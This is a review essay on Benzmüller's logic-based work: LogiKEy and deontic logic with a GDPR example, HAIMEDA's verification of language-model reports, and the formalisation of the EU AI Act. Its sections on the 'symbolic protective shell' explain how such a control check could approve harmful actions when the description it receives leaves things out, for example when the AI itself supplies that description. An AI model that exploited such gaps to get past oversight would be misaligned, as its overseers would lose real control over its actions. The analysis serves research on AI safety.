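The Gödel studies depended on being able to change the logic and see what happened to the argument. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) want proof assistants to support this in general. They defend the LogiKEy method, the framework Benzmüller later used for machine ethics, and oppose what they call "logical imperialism", the rigid use of one built-in logic for large libraries of proofs.

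Benzmüller and colleagues' main example is Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean. Everything in it rests on one foundation, which includes classical logic and the axiom of choice. Such libraries also adopt conventions for convenience, such as 1/0 = 0. Users can then prove that something equals 1/0, which few philosophers of mathematics would accept as a discovery about numbers. Benzmüller and colleagues worry that later users, including AI systems, will mistake such conventions for neutral facts.

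The practical case for Mathlib is strong, and they concede much of it. A shared foundation lets the parts of a very large library work together. The convention about zero lets a prover rewrite (x + y)/z as x/z + y/z without first checking that z is not zero. They ask only that such choices be visible and open to revision, a more modest demand than the word "imperialism" suggests.

Benzmüller's work also shows that Lean's foundation does not prevent people from using other logics. He moved all thirty files of the 2025 study to Lean without changing any statements. However, he missed the tools Sledgehammer and Nitpick, which have no counterpart in Lean's core. Without them, he could still prove known results again, but exploring a new question would have been much harder.

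Zalta offers a more philosophical alternative, a single system rich enough for both mathematics and metaphysics. It distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes "encodes" being a detective, because that is part of the character, but does not "exemplify" it as a living detective does. Benzmüller and colleagues object that people who reject such distinctions would have to work against the system. They also point out that when Kirchner embedded Zalta's theory in HOL, he found that a known paradox had reappeared in it, and the theory was then corrected.

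That is a good reason to examine any foundation from outside, but Zalta can accept it and still hold that one foundation is correct. The pluralists also rely on a single meta-logic, HOL, in nearly all their work. They say they could replace it and chose it because it is well understood and has good automation. Those reasons are practical, much like those Mathlib's defenders give for their own choice.

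## How did this work lead to machine ethics, and what does Benzmüller say about safe AI?

In the late 2010s Benzmüller held a visiting post at the University of Luxembourg alongside his position in Berlin. He worked there with Leon van der Torre and Xavier Parent, who study deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Many deontic logics define obligation using possible worlds, so Benzmüller could embed them in higher-order logic (HOL) much as he had embedded the modal logics for Gödel's argument. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) described the resulting framework, LogiKEy, in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. It is meant to help people write explicit moral and legal rules for autonomous machines and test those rules before a machine uses them.

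### Duties that arise from broken duties

In standard deontic logic, "it ought to be that p" means that p is true in every ideal world, that is, one in which everyone does what they should. This is the "necessarily" of modal logic, except that the relation R now links each world to its ideal alternatives. The one condition on R is that every world has at least one ideal alternative. This rules out conflicting duties, because p and not-p can't both be true in the same world.

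The logic fails on "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which arise when someone has violated another obligation. Benzmüller and colleagues found an example in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
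4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The third rule comes from outside the GDPR, for example from a contract with the customer. Standard deontic logic produces a contradiction here, although most people would see none. By rule 1, the company processes Peter's data lawfully in every ideal world, so by rule 3 it also keeps the data in every ideal world. But by rule 2 and the facts, it ought to erase the data, so it erases the data in every ideal world. There is at least one ideal world, and in that world the company both keeps and erases the data.

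In Isabelle, Nitpick found no model of the rules, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the provers also proved that the company must erase the data, that it must keep them, and that someone ought to kill Mary, another person in the example.

System E, a logic by the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist, avoids the problem by ranking worlds from better to worse. "Given q, it ought to be that p" means that p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. Suppose that in the best world the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, in the next best it processes them unlawfully and erases them, and in the worst it processes them unlawfully and keeps them. All three rules then hold, because the best world overall is lawful, the company keeps the data in the best lawful world, and it erases them in the best unlawful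 world. Nitpick found a model of the rules and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

But system E has a limitation for a machine that has to act. The best world overall is still one in which the company keeps Peter's data, so the unconditional statement "the company ought to erase the data" does not follow. The user has to ask what the company ought to do given that it has processed the data unlawfully. Another logic in LogiKEy, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, separates ideal duties from actual ones.

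### The layers of LogiKEy

Benzmüller and colleagues now describe LogiKEy as having four layers, with the host logic, HOL, at the bottom and object logics such as system E in the next layer up. Embedding system E takes about thirty lines of code. Nitpick then checks that the definitions are consistent, and provers can test whether the logic's known axioms follow from them. The developers also prove by hand that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid in HOL.

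The third layer holds domain theories, such as the GDPR rules. Users can check with the tools whether the rules contradict each other and which duties follow from them. If an expected duty does not follow, Nitpick can often produce a counterexample that shows why. At the top layer, application programs check whether a particular action complies with the rules. A problem at one layer can lead users to change a lower one, as when the GDPR example failed and they replaced the logic beneath it.

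A more ambitious domain theory is the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth's "Principle of Generic Consistency". Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to achieve it, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since the same reasoning applies to every agent, each must grant the others that right. To formalize this argument, David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic for words like "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. Isabelle verified the argument after they fixed some minor problems that they found with the provers' help. As with Gödel's argument, the verification doesn't show whether the premises are true, and philosophers have disputed them for decades.

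The top layer was the least developed. Benzmüller and colleagues name self-driving cars, smart homes and social robots as applications but leave deployment to future research.

### From "Reasonable Machines" to Bamberg

In 2020 Benzmüller was the first Una Europa Visiting Professor at the Free University of Berlin, according to the University of Bamberg. Una Europa is an alliance of European universities. That year he and Bertram Lomfeld, a legal scholar at the Free University, published the manifesto *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020). It starts from a finding in moral psychology that people often act on intuition and work out their reasons afterwards. Society tolerates this as long as the reasons meet its moral and legal standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld propose treating AI systems the same way, so that a learned model may stay opaque if a second component can justify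 its decisions by explicit norms.

This is more convincing as a way to control actions than as a way to explain them. Whether an action breaks a rule often doesn't depend on how the machine arrived at it. But a justification found afterwards may be unrelated to the cause of the decision, and a program that searches for any acceptable reason will easily find one if the rules are loose. Benzmüller and Lomfeld also allow the second component to be another neural network. They consider its opacity less of a problem if its reasons consistently meet the standards, but using a neural network here gives up much of the advantage of explicit logic.

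The manifesto called for substantial funding. In his 2025 chapter on symbolic control of AI, Benzmüller writes that he had sought money for hybrid and safe AI since the late 2010s, both nationally and in Berlin, without success. He partly blames a German funding policy of catching up with others, for example in machine learning, rather than getting ahead of them. This is one applicant's view, and the reviewers may have had other reasons.

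Since moving to Bamberg in 2022, Benzmüller has continued to work closely with researchers in Luxembourg. Their recent papers use LogiKEy to formalise the right to know and mental privacy.

### Checking a language model's reports

The most practical recent result from Bamberg concerns facts rather than norms. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness write damage reports on medical devices. The expert has a legal duty of confidentiality, so the system runs entirely on a local computer. It uses a fairly small language model that the developers trained further on 899 old reports.

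Before the model writes anything, a logical check makes sure that it has enough information. To describe damage, the model needs either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved. After the model writes the text, the system compares dates and identifiers with the source. It accepts the same date in another format, but flags a serial number that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. Free text can't be compared this exactly, so the system uses several similarity measures, including a neural one, to judge whether the source supports a statement.

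Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times, using correct statements, statements with planted errors and texts with information removed.

| What the system checked | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The check was perfect only where the developers could list the requirements in advance. It missed 17% of even the invented dates and identifiers, probably because an exact comparison helps only if the program's patterns find the item in the text. It missed more than a quarter of the invented statements, which is too many for a legal report unless a person also checks it.

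The expert also wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without, and took 30% less time with it. Writing time fell by half, but the final review took twice as long. The 30% figure is only a rough indication because it comes from six reports by one expert, who had helped to develop the system. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge the small sample, and they did not test whether users come to trust the system too much.

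### Strong AI and the nearer danger

In the 2025 chapter, Benzmüller defines strong AI as AI that surpasses human abilities in all or nearly all areas, and says he does not expect it immediately. He is more worried about people carelessly using powerful but imperfect systems in critical areas, including the military. He supports regulation and calls the EU's AI Act a good start, but wants governments to implement it properly and extend it internationally. The Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes, so it does not cover all the uses that worry him.

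His technical proposal is a "symbolic protective shell" around an AI system. The system may propose actions by any method, but before it carries out a critical one, a separate component checks the action against explicit ethical and legal rules and blocks it if it fails. Safety then depends less on the AI system, which is hard to verify, than on the shell, which developers could ideally prove correct.

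The proposal is attractive because checking an action is often easier than choosing a good one. But the shell can check an action only against the description it is given. If the description leaves out a bystander, even a correct shell may approve an action that harms that person. Developers therefore can't ignore the rest of the system, especially if the AI itself supplies the description.

### The prime-number parrot

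Benzmüller supports his case for symbolic methods with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trains a neural network, which he calls the "prime-number parrot", on the numbers up to a billion, each marked as prime or not prime. The network would probably recognise primes faster and better than most people. But it would not understand what a prime number is, and could not explain why 999,999,937 is one. If it got a larger number wrong, nobody could find and correct the mistake, whereas a programmer could do so with an explicit algorithm.

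In 2026, AI models settled major open problems in mathematics, and proof checkers confirmed some of the proofs. These results refute the idea that learned models can only repeat patterns without giving reasons, because a proof is the kind of reason that Benzmüller's parrot lacks. The parrot was never a good model of current AI, because Benzmüller gave it only marked numbers, while a language model also learns from definitions, textbooks and proofs. He concedes that the parrot's ignorance is therefore no surprise.

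The results also weaken a broader claim in the chapter. Benzmüller holds that strong AI needs a merger of symbolic and learned methods, unless someone can explain convincingly why symbolic abilities should emerge from learning alone. They now seem to emerge to a large extent, even if nobody can fully explain why. He could reply that a language model working with a proof checker is already hybrid AI, which is true by his definition, but this doesn't cover cases where the model found the proof before the checker was used. His estimate that strong AI is not close also looks less likely to be right, since one ability he expected of it was to explore mathematical theories better than people can.

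His argument about trust still holds. Mathematicians can accept a model's proof without understanding the model, because they can check the proof separately. The protective shell relies on the same kind of separate check. However, mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, while people disagree about which moral rules a machine should follow.

### Who writes the norms, and who translates them?

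Benzmüller and Lomfeld would leave the norms to "regulating bodies" and want politically legitimate procedures for changing them. This is reasonable for self-driving cars in a democracy, where road traffic law already exists. It is less reassuring for weapons, because the government that writes the rules for them also uses them.

Someone has to turn norms into formulas. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), Lara Lawniczak and Benzmüller examined what this would require for the AI Act. Besides duties, permissions and prohibitions, they found exceptions, vague terms, and references to time and to what companies believe about their products. Each of these may need its own kind of logic. They encoded parts of Article 5, which bans certain AI practices, and the tools drew the expected conclusions from sample cases.

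The formulas do not quite match the law, however. The Act bans certain harmful manipulation that has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, but the formula covers only systems with that purpose. The Act's ban on social scoring applies to anyone, while the formula covers only scoring by or for public authorities. The formulas may follow an earlier draft of the Act. The mismatch matters little in a first experiment, but a real compliance checker with these formulas would approve systems that the law forbids. Provers can't detect such mistakes, because they work only from the formulas.

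The facts need translating too. The GDPR example assumes that the company processed Peter's data unlawfully, which in a real case is often the point in dispute. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that legal texts leave many terms open on purpose and that LogiKEy does not remove this difficulty. They respond that experts can use the tools to try out different readings and see what follows from each.

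Language models could do some of the translation from text into logic, and Benzmüller sees great potential in this. But according to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), checking that a formula keeps the meaning of the original text is still "an open challenge". Logical tools give rigorous feedback on only part of the meaning, and although language models can judge all of it, there is no guarantee that their judgments are correct.

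Some researchers suggest that a good enough language model could judge the result itself, making a separate symbolic checker unnecessary. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of symbolic checking, argues that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers. It also points out that when a model translates a problem for a proof assistant such as Lean, Lean still certifies the answer. That is a good argument for keeping the checker, but a certified answer can still be wrong if the model translated the problem badly.

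### Does the method scale?

Benzmüller calls symbolic AI systems fragile, because a change in their field of use can require repairs that only experts can make. They usually work in narrow, well-defined areas, and writing the rules for a complex, changing environment may take so much work that it is nearly impossible. This is a serious limitation, since traffic and war are such environments. He hopes hybrid systems will combine the strengths of both approaches. The shell also has a smaller task than the system inside it, because it needs to check only the critical actions.

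Another objection is that HOL is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that many practical questions belong to simpler parts of HOL that programs can decide, and that Isabelle and Leo-III pass these to specialised tools. Their experiments support this for small examples. Even so, some questions will go unanswered in the time available. The provers in the GDPR study had 20 seconds, which is acceptable for legal work but too long for a car in traffic. A shell that gets no answer in time must either allow the action or block it, and blocking could be as dangerous as allowing, for example if it stops a car from braking.

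More expressive logics make this harder. For the AI Act, Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried a logic that can express who must bring something about, which matters because the Act gives different duties to providers and importers. Nitpick could not confirm that the embedding was consistent, presumably because the logic has only infinite models and Nitpick looks for finite ones. They then extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. Nitpick found models with at most two possible worlds for one version, and with only one world for the other.

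HAIMEDA's input check, by contrast, takes less than 20 milliseconds. It uses much simpler logic than LogiKEy, and its rules cover a single kind of report.
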